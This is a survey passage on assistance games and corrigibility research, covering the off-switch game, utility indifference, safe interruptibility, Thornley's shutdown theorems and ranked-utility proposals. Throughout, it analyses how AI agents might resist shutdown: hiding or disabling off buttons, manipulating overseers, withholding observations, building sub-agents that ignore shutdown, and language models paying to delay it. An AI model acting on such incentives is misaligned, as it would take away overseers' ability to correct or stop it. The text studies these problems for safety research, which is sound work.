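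A robot that never expects H to teach can also become impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, had a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. When H comes to place the third of four blocks, the first shape requires it to go at the side, while the second allows either the side or the top. H wants the first shape and puts the block at the side. A robot that expects plain expert behaviour reasons that someone building the second shape would do the same half the time, so the odds of the first shape only double. If the robot gave it a probability of 0.2 before, the new figure is

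(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33,

and the robot completes the second shape. Putting the block on top would have led to the second shape too. Whenever the robot starts with less than 1/3 on the first shape, H has no move that produces it.

A robot that expects H to teach it will infer from a block at the side that H wants the first shape, because someone who wanted the second would have used the top to avoid confusion. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning solves the game exactly, for a class of games in which actions can identify goals this clearly. The drawback is that if H wants the second shape but puts the block at the side without thinking, the robot will now build the wrong one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot is still easier to steer, because H always has some way to make it build either shape.

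### The off-switch game

The best-known result about assistance games concerns whether a robot would let a person, H, switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question to one decision. The robot is considering an action whose value to H is U. It can act without consulting H, switch itself off (which has value 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, H either allows the action or presses the off switch.

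Suppose the robot thinks U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot leaves the switch alone and waits, and H always judges correctly, H allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is 0.4 more than acting at once. The paper proves that a robot assisting a perfectly rational H never loses by waiting, and strictly gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

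The robot gains from waiting only if H's decision depends on U. If the robot were switched off at random, waiting would give an average payoff between 0 and the expected value of U, so the robot would do at least as well by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

Now let H make the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is worth

0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e,

which beats 0.2 only if e is below 0.4. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, where p is at least 1/2, waiting is worth p − e and acting is worth 2p − 1. The robot waits only if e is less than 1 − p, which is its own chance of being wrong if it acts alone. A robot that is 95% sure of itself therefore defers only to people who err less than 5% of the time. The paper's own example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch.

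Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a slightly more realistic model of error, in which H allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)) and is therefore more reliable when more is at stake. The number β measures how erratic H is. With stakes of ±1, β = 1 gives an error rate of about 0.27 and the robot waits, while β = 3 gives about 0.42 and it acts. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

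Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

E[π′] is the average rate at which H's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that H overrules the robot's best guess. If H is responsive to U, the robot's uncertainty about U favours waiting, while confidence that the action is good or bad counts against it.

A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, because it doesn't know which actions to propose. In the paper's simulations, the value to H was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian figure, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when more actions were available.

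### When each knows something the other does not

The theorem about a rational H also assumes that H knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their main example, H wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

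| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, H can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. H refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best policy for the pair is for the robot to run legacy code without asking and wait only with modern code, which yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The robot therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though H is perfectly rational and they have the same goals.

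If H knows everything the robot knows, or the two can communicate fully, the robot can always defer without lowering the expected payoff. In the example, a robot that tells H which code it has can leave every decision to H, and the payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving H only some of the missing information, or adding a limited channel of communication, sometimes makes the robot defer less. The extra information never lowers the best expected payoff, but achieving it may require the robot to act alone more often.

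The same gap in knowledge can give a well-meaning robot reasons to hide things. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, add to the 2016 definition a set of observations for each player and a rule O for how those observations depend on the state and actions. They say that the robot interferes when it takes an action that tells H less than another action with the same effects and immediate reward. They found three incentives to do so:

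- The robot may need to signal private information to H, and what it chooses to hide can serve as the signal.
- The robot may want to find out H's preferences. Say today's apple is bruised. If the robot labels it, an H who thinks only of today's lunch takes the orange regardless of taste. If the robot leaves off the label, H takes a favourite, and the robot knows what to buy for the rest of the month.
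- H may make more mistakes with full information than with less of it.

The second incentive disappears if H can tell the robot directly or plays optimally. Even with the first incentive, some optimal pair of policies always exists in which the robot's policy as a whole does not interfere, although H may have to follow an unnatural convention for sending messages. Finding optimal policies in these games is also NEXP-hard in general, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time. The efficient reduction to a POMDP does not apply here because it depended on θ being the only secret.

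### A robot that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only by seeing whether H presses the switch. "The Off-Switch Game" points out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Critics developed this into an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference.

Suppose H errs 10% of the time in judging the earlier action, which is good with probability 0.6. Waiting for H is then worth 0.5. If the robot could first study H for a month, until its own judgement of the action was wrong only 2% of the time, studying and then deciding alone would be worth 0.58. If H might press the switch during that month, the robot has a reason to prevent that now. The robot defers only while it has more to learn from H, and it can foresee when that will end.

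Making the robot believe that H's behaviour reveals nothing about θ would not help, because H's use of the switch would then reveal nothing either, and the robot would have no reason to respect it. The robot has reason to defer to H only because H's behaviour is evidence about θ, and that same evidence can teach the robot enough about θ that it no longer has reason to defer.

Defenders of assistance games reply that nothing has gone wrong in this example. If the robot's model is correct, its error rate really is 2% and H gets 0.58 instead of 0.5. A robot with a long future would also have good reason to learn thoroughly before doing anything drastic. If it has a billion years left, a thousand years of research uses about a millionth of that time, so the research is worthwhile if it has a better than one-in-a-million chance of doubling the result.

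This is correct, but studying people only settles the questions that the prior leaves open. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Russell's group at Berkeley. It gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. Such an AI could study people carefully, learn the right colour, and still fill the universe with paperclips. The two sides largely agree about the mathematics, but they disagree about whether anyone can write a prior from which a robot would reliably learn the right values, and whether it is acceptable to have no working off switch if that attempt fails. I find it hard to take reassurance from the off-switch theorem on the second point, since people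 mostly want an off switch in case the design is wrong.

### A mistake in the reward function

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game in standard form, where chance draws the action's utility from a probability distribution that both players know. A real robot has whatever distribution its programmers gave it. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) works out what can happen when the programmers make an error.

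In Carey's first game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1 to H, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The robot has the right formula with 90% probability, but otherwise a sign error makes it value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. A faulty robot therefore values the risky action at 2 or 54 and always prefers it to the safe one, whatever it learns about θ and whatever H orders. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. At best, H gains 1 from the cases where θ is 0 and 0.45 from those where θ is 1 and the robot works, so the total expected value is at most −1.05.

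Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats it as more evidence about θ and carries on. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the instruction, H can order the safe action first, then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. Working robots then yield 1 and faulty ones yield 0, for an expected value of 0.9. Carey shows that this protection fails if the robot can avoid situations where the button works, which is a problem for attempts to impose shutdown requirements directly.

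Carey's numbers are consistent with the theorem in the off-switch game, which requires the robot's beliefs about θ to be correct, but they show how much depends on that requirement. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that the robot check its own model by obeying H for a fixed number of steps and then testing how well the model predicts H's orders. Carey replies that a system with defences against some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has another kind. That's a fair point, but it applies to most safety measures, and a check that catches common errors would still be worth having.

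### Two explanations of the same behaviour

Even if the programmers made no mistakes and the robot could watch H indefinitely, the robot would still face a problem that more data can't solve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns R into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's intelligence, biases and bad habits. A robot that knows H's policy π perfectly still has to split it into p and R, with p(R) = π.

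Say H always eats oranges and always leaves apples. One explanation is that H is rational and has a reward of +1 for oranges and −1 for apples. Another is that H has the opposite tastes and is perfectly anti-rational, so that H always picks the worst option. To see that this works in general, define the planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

and the two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. If the robot starts with probability 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second, it will still have 0.7 and 0.3 after a thousand oranges. Asking H doesn't help either, because an anti-rational apple lover would say "oranges". A third explanation is that H has no preferences at all and a planner that produces this policy regardless. In fact, any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the robot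 does, some reward function exists under which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between the value it obtains and the best it could have obtained.

A preference for simple explanations probably wouldn't pick out the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, as Solomonoff's prior does for AIXI. Putting a minus sign in front of both p and R adds only a few bits, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one. Both are probably simpler than the true explanation, which would have to quantify H's quirks. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result about minus signs is proved for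 programming languages in which negation takes only a few bits, but the claim that the true explanation is more complex is an informal conjecture with qualitative support.

People constantly infer one another's wishes and often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which they did not get from observation alone. A designer can build such assumptions into the robot, and could easily start by ruling out perfectly anti-rational people. Ordinary cases are harder. If H says every morning that they want to eat more fruit but leaves the apple every evening, H may be weak-willed or may just not want the apple. Two reasonable designers could give the robot different assumptions here, and no record of H's behaviour would show which designer was right.

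In practice, researchers choose a standard model of how people act and accept that it is somewhat wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) analyse the three most common models, which assume that people act optimally, act optimally with random noise, or maximize a quantity called causal entropy. For each model, they work out exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from it before the inferred reward goes wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to every form of misspecification. It measures error with specially chosen distances between reward functions, because a simple numerical difference can be misleading. For example, rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 for an orange are nearly equal but call for opposite behaviour.

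### Playing the game at scale

For years, researchers solved only toy versions of these games. In a recent theoretical advance, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, H sees a preference θ, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees H's action but not θ, and responds. The paper compares the total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. There are far too many pairs to try one by one. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion.

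Their algorithms run in polynomial time and reach a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomized algorithms could quickly solve every problem in NP, something most computer scientists doubt. These are the first efficient algorithms for repeated assistance games with a proof of performance, but they include one for H to follow as well as one for the assistant. The sequence of preferences must also be fixed in advance, so nothing the assistant does can change what H wants.

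*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only H sees the blueprint of the house, which serves as θ. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with ten block types, and a player has over 20,000 possible actions, though usually only a few are valid. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns +1, and doing it wrongly earns −1.

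PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. Most early guesses about the blueprint are wrong and lose points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated guessing the goal from deciding what to do. Their system, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell, and another predicts what H will do next. The other two parts propose actions and estimate how well things are going. The search uses both predictions. With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158, while the best version of PPO built about 7%.

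The choice of simulated person mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models of them. Two models trained only to maximize reward predicted people's actions badly. They finished 96% or 97% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The best compromise used imitation to suggest actions and search to choose among them, and it finished 44% in five minutes. So the assumption that H acts optimally was badly wrong even in a game with a blueprint and a clear score.

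Real participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. They gave 4.0 to an expert human helper and 1.7 to an assistant trained to imitate one. The imitation training was similar to the first stage of training a chatbot. The AssistanceZero assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed, and it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks itself. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant trained on human ratings, the usual second stage for chatbots, because people would find it hard to rate a single action, such as a step to the left.

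They suggest applying the method to language models. Chat messages would be the actions, and θ would be a hidden task description. One language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They argue that this would reward an assistant for asking questions and give it less reason to deceive the user, since the judge can see the real task. The proposal is plausible, but the judge's verdict is only a proxy for the goal, so an assistant may learn to please the judge instead. The Minecraft experiments avoided this problem because their score was the goal by definition.

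### What the game takes as given

Once Θ, P₀ and a policy for H are specified, the robot's best response is mathematically well defined. People who disagree about the File Deletion game can then settle the matter with a table and some arithmetic. They may still disagree about the game's inputs, such as whether H errs 10% or 40% of the time, or whether H left an apple uneaten by preference or by mistake. Dewey's P(U | h) must also be supplied as an input, although researchers can test a model of how people act against recordings, as Laidlaw and colleagues did.

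The definition also describes a robot whose beliefs about θ are written into its design. Developers of large language models don't design the model's reasoning this way. They train the model until it behaves well on the training data. Many internal processes could produce that behaviour, and only some of them keep track of what the user might want. AssistanceZero has a component trained to predict the goal, so its developers could at least inspect its predictions. They could build that component because they already knew that every goal was an arrangement of ten kinds of block.

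## Corrigibility: specifying an agent that accepts shutdown

A robot in an assistance game lets H switch it off because H's decision is evidence about a goal they share. That reason no longer applies once the robot has learned enough, and it may never apply if the programmers gave the robot the wrong prior. Other research tries to specify an agent that accepts shutdown whatever its goal is, even if its programmers got the goal wrong. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction even though most goals give it a reason to resist. They wanted such an agent to let its programmers change it or turn it off, to avoid deceiving them, to repair safety measures that break, and to build only agents that are also corrigible. They started with a much smaller case, an agent with a shutdown button.

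### Two goals and a button

The model has three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, then observes whether H has pressed the button, then takes a final action a₂. The programmers have written two utility functions. U_N is the normal goal, a first attempt at saying what they want, which may be wrong. U_S rewards shutting down safely. The task is to combine them into a single utility function U that meets five requirements:

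1. If H presses the button, U makes the agent shut down.
2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. U makes the agent build sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands as well.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The obvious combination is to use U_N if H leaves the button alone and U_S if H presses it. Suppose a day's shopping is worth 10 to the fruit robot, and shutting down after a press is worth some constant c. By default H presses the button with probability 0.4. For 1 unit of lost shopping, the robot can hide the button, which cuts the probability to 0.1, or behave alarmingly, which raises it to 0.9. Its options are then worth

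- 0.6 × 10 + 0.4c = 6 + 0.4c for leaving the button alone;
- 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c for hiding it;
- 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c for alarming H.

The robot does better by hiding the button than by leaving it alone if c is below 7, and by alarming H if c is above 10.2. Soares and colleagues prove that thresholds like these exist whenever the agent can change the chance of a press at some loss of utility. As that loss shrinks, the safe range between the thresholds narrows towards 10, the value of a normal day. No constant stays right for long, because the value of the day can change. If the robot finds a sale that makes the day worth 20, a c of 10 gives it a reason to hide the button again.

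### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, lets the payment for shutting down adjust itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, U equals U_N if H does not press the button and U_S + f(a₁) if H does, where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The correction f is the utility the agent would have expected without a press minus the utility it expects from U_S. Let U_S be 1 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. If the robot leaves the button alone, f is 10 − 1 = 9. After a press, shutting down is worth 1 + 9 = 10 and carrying on is worth 9, so the robot shuts down. Before a press, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and hiding it or alarming H is worth 9, whatever H does, so the robot leaves it alone. If the sale doubles the value of the day, f rises too.

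This meets the first requirement, and it seems to meet the second and third, because the agent will not give up any U_N to change the chance of a press. It fails the fourth completely. Suppose the robot is writing software for a delivery van. Software that stops the van when H presses the button takes slightly longer to write, which lowers the value of the day to 9.9. If the robot leaves that feature out, the van will drive on after a press, and U_S will be −1,000. But f then becomes 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so a press is worth −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 to the robot, and it leaves the feature out. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice however small the saving and however large the harm. For the same reason, an indifferent agent need not preserve equipment that it uses only when shutting down, as Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control*.

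The second and third requirements also fail, because the agent always maximizes E[U_N | no press; a₁] and so plans as if H will never press the button. In an example from the 2015 paper, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10 and builds it. An agent that can't reach its button might arrange to do something destructive whenever U_N turns out low, so that people shut it down. If H tends to press the button when U_N is high, the agent has a reason to change H.

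The timing of the compensation also matters. Carey examined a version that sets the compensation only when the robot reaches the state where H can press the button, and found that the robot may still have a reason to avoid that state.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about successors, because the compensation that makes the agent indifferent also makes up for the runaway van. According to Carey and Everitt, a variant called causal indifference does give the agent reasons to stay ready for shutdown and to avoid building sub-agents that ignore shutdown commands. But in 2023 they knew of no algorithm that met every requirement. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for modifying any goal to meet every requirement except the fourth, and an extension for the fourth.

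### Interrupting an agent while it learns

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Armstrong solved the narrower problem of how people can interrupt an agent during training without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Suppose the fruit robot earns 10 for taking the short route to the market and 8 for taking the long one. On half of its short-route trips, H turns it back and it earns 0. A robot that averages its experience will value the short route at 5 and start taking the long one, where H never interferes.

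*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates the formal set-up. An interruption scheme consists of a signal that someone wants to interrupt, a policy that the agent must follow when interrupted, and a probability θ_t that the interruption takes effect at time t. This probability starts low enough for the agent to keep exploring and approaches 1 over time. An agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, the policy it learns under this scheme would be optimal in a world without interruptions.

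Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property if it explores enough. It updates the value of a state using the best action available in the next state, even when H forces the agent to take a different one, so it still values the short route at 10. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually took, which produces the 5. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested the idea on a small grid where the agent had a 50% chance of being interrupted on the way to its goal, unless it first stepped on a button that disabled the interruptions. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed the interruptions, while A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to disable them. Orseau and Armstrong found a modification that makes Sarsa safely interruptible, but developers mostly train language models with methods like A2C.

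Even where it works, safe interruptibility guarantees only that training never rewards the agent for avoiding interruption. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) notes that the agent might still generalize badly and resist shutdown after deployment.

### Why ordinary preferences lead to the button

The theorems of 2015 concern agents that maximize expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wanted to know how much weaker the assumptions could be. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These choices change the probability of a press but nothing about what happens afterwards. Thornley's First Theorem has six premises:

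- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- It looks at least one step ahead and values its actions by where it expects them to lead.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- Moving probability between outcomes it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a higher chance of getting X rather than Y.

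An agent like this will reliably try to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button, whichever it prefers. Even a slight preference leads to manipulation when manipulation doesn't set back the agent's other goals.

The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have such a preference. It keeps the premises about transitivity and available options and adds completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts before an early or late shutdown. It prefers more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. Pairing each of the 6 early-shutdown outcomes with each of the 6 late ones gives 36 pairs. If the agent is indifferent between 3 facts with an early shutdown and 2 facts with a late one, it must prefer 4 facts with an early shutdown to 2 with a late one.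 By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent about at most 6 of the pairs, so it has a preference about at least 30.

An agent usually has to give up something to manipulate its shutdown button, and the Third Theorem concerns how much it would give up. The theorem represents the agent's success at each step by a number, and assumes that the agent cares only about these numbers and when the button is pressed. It also assumes that the agent is patient enough to make some trades between present and future success. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, and has no preference between shutting down now and shutting down after a step with no discoveries. Then it would give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown and discover the 101. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

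To avoid these conclusions, a designer has to make the agent violate one of the premises. One obvious way is to train it to dislike manipulating the button, but nobody can currently tell whether that dislike would be general or strong enough. An agent that has learned not to block H's hand may still mislead H, build a decoy button or get another agent to help. Utility indifference makes the agent's preferences depend on the available options, which has the faults already described. Thornley chose to give up the completeness premise.

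### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

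The fruit robot would always choose a short trajectory with 4 pieces of fruit over a short one with 3, but would choose at random between either of them and a long trajectory with 10. No utility function fits this pattern, because it would have to give the long trajectory the same value as both short ones while giving the two short ones different values.

In the real world an agent can't choose a trajectory, only a gamble over trajectories. Thornley proves that his condition, together with some others, implies that the agent is neutral, meaning roughly that it won't give anything up to shift probability between trajectories of different lengths. Suppose that leaving the button alone gives the robot an even chance of a short run with 2 pieces of fruit or a long run with 10. Blocking the button leaves the robot with one less piece of fruit in either case, but makes the long run 90% likely.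 Blocking has the higher average, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2 against 6, so a robot that maximizes the average blocks the button. A neutral robot compares the options at each length separately. It leaves the button alone because blocking gives it less fruit in both the short run (1 instead of 2) and the long run (9 instead of 10).

To train this behaviour, Thornley and colleagues put an agent through a series of runs in the same environment, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays the end of the run. In run i, a coin of value c earns

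λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the current length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most coins it could collect at that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first two runs were long, then the third run has a multiplier of 0.9 if it is long and about 1.11 if it is short. The agent therefore gets more reward if it varies the length. But it can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate, and its best option is to choose a length at random and collect as many coins as possible at that length. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximizes this reward does both perfectly, provided the series has more than one run.

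Their first experiments used very simple agents, each trained in a single small grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested neural networks in grids they had not seen. It measured neutrality by how evenly the agent spread its choices over lengths, and usefulness by the fraction of available coins the agent collected at the length it chose. The two training methods gave neutrality scores of 0.75 and 0.77 out of 1, and both gave a usefulness score of 0.74. These agents were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained on ordinary rewards, which surprised the team.

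An updated account of the work, *towards shutdownable agents*, describes training two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. After training, the probability of choosing a long trajectory fell from 0.995 to 0.487 for Qwen and from 0.789 to 0.502 for Llama. The team then gave the models 500 prompts of a kind they had not trained on. As in the robot's choice about blocking the button, delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length.

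| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

Training on outcomes that involved no uncertainty carried over to gambles, as the theory predicts, but accepting a lower score to influence shutdown 30% or 23% of the time is still far from never doing so. Llama also learned something cruder than neutrality, because it was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every length. The models chose between labelled options with the scores written out, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that has to discover for itself that it could disable a button.

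### Objections to incomplete preferences

One objection is that an agent that chooses at random between trajectory lengths in training might also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues reply that this confuses choosing between trajectories with choosing between gambles over them. Resisting shutdown in the real world shifts probability from one trajectory length to another, and a neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to do that. But neutrality alone does not rule out resistance that requires no sacrifice.

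A more general worry is that incomplete preferences let an agent trade its way to a loss. Suppose the robot starts with a short trajectory worth 4 pieces of fruit. It has no preference between this and a long one worth 10, so it may swap. It may then swap the long trajectory for a short one worth 3, which it likes less than the one it started with. The robot can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. But then, once it has given up the short trajectory worth 4, it will always keep the long one when offered the short one worth 3, so its past choices can make it act as if it prefers to stay on. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) arrives at incomplete preferences differently, by modelling the shutdown problem as an assistance game in which every act includes an instruction to shut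 down or not.

Successors are a problem here too. Thornley concedes that if creating a sub-agent looks worthwhile at every length, the agent will create one, and nothing in its preferences guarantees that the new agent will accept shutdown. He replies that the easiest way for an AI to make another agent is to copy itself, and the copy will be neutral too. A different kind of agent would need training, which would give the original an alignment problem of its own. He adds that a neutral agent won't spend resources to keep its sub-agents secret, so people would probably notice them. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the problem is manageable, but they are predictions about how such agents would behave and don't establish the incentive that the fourth requirement calls for.

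### Ranked goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to meet all five requirements with a utility function that has five parts, ranked by weight. It begins with an impossibility result about POMDPs with a shutdown action worth 0, an action that permanently replaces the agent's reward with a constant more than twice as high as any real reward, and catastrophic states that earn positive reward by mistake. No single reward function meets all five requirements in every POMDP of this kind. Nayebi's agent instead maximizes α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, where

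- U₁ is +1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off;
- U₂ penalizes any change in the expected chance that the off switch works;
- U₃ is +1 if everything the agent tells H is true, and −1 otherwise;
- U₄ penalizes actions that change how well the agent could achieve a range of other objectives, as irreversible actions tend to do;
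- U₅ is the ordinary task.

The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on lower-ranked utilities can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. Suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1 and every irreversible action gets the full penalty of −1. Weights of 10, 5, 4, 3 and 1 then satisfy the conditions. Acting without approval loses 20 on U₁, and the agent could gain at most 5 + 8 + 3 + 2 = 18 on everything else. Nayebi proves that in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, an optimal agent always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible actions, and only then pursues the task.

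The proof is fairly simple because the utility function rewards these behaviours directly. Soares and colleagues had considered and rejected adding penalties for deception and for blocking the button, because they thought an agent with a reason to mislead people would search for ways the penalties didn't cover. Nayebi's theorem excludes that case by assuming that the five parts measure the right things in every possible history. The weighted sum is also a single reward function, so it seems to escape the impossibility result only because the game in the theorem has no action that overwrites the reward.

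Nayebi allows for errors in learning the five parts. The paper's abstract describes these as mean squared errors, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over all histories, which is much harder to establish from data. With the weights above, the learned utility must be within about 0.0017 of the true one everywhere, on a scale from −23 to 15, to guarantee that the agent misbehaves less than 1% of the time.

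A further theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents, which inherit the five parts by construction. It bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, but its conditions are very restrictive. Each of the three safety margins it defines must exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B is the sum of the weights when the task is worth at most 1. The smallest margin is less than α₄, while B is more than 4α₄ because the three weights above α₄ are larger. γ must therefore be below 1/9, which means the theorem applies only to agents that value a reward at the next step at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Widening the gaps between the weights does not help, because B grows with them. Thornley's Third Theorem suggests that agents this impatient would give up little to manipulate a button anyway.

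Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these conditions. Given any computer program, one can build an agent that idles while the program runs and misbehaves if the program ever stops. A general test for misbehaviour would therefore also determine which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. The result is closely related to Rice's theorem, and it does not rule out proving that a particular agent is safe. Nayebi argues that a randomized algorithm can check safety over a fixed number of steps in polynomial time. But if such a check relies on sampling runs, it would almost certainly miss an agent that misbehaves in only one in 10³⁰ runs.

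### A measure that rewarded ruin

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2024 that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that it has no other goal to protect from correction. *3a. Towards Formal Corrigibility* (Harms, 2024) proposes a formula, although Harms thought finding a clear and simple concept was more important than finding an exact formula. The AI would maximize a person's power, which Harms defined as how much better things go by the person's values when the person acts on them than when the person acts on unrelated values.

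In a simplified form, let f(s, t) be the outcome that the AI brings about for a person whose real values are s and who acts on values t. Draw two sets of values, v and v′, independently from a fixed distribution. The person's power is the average of

v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)).

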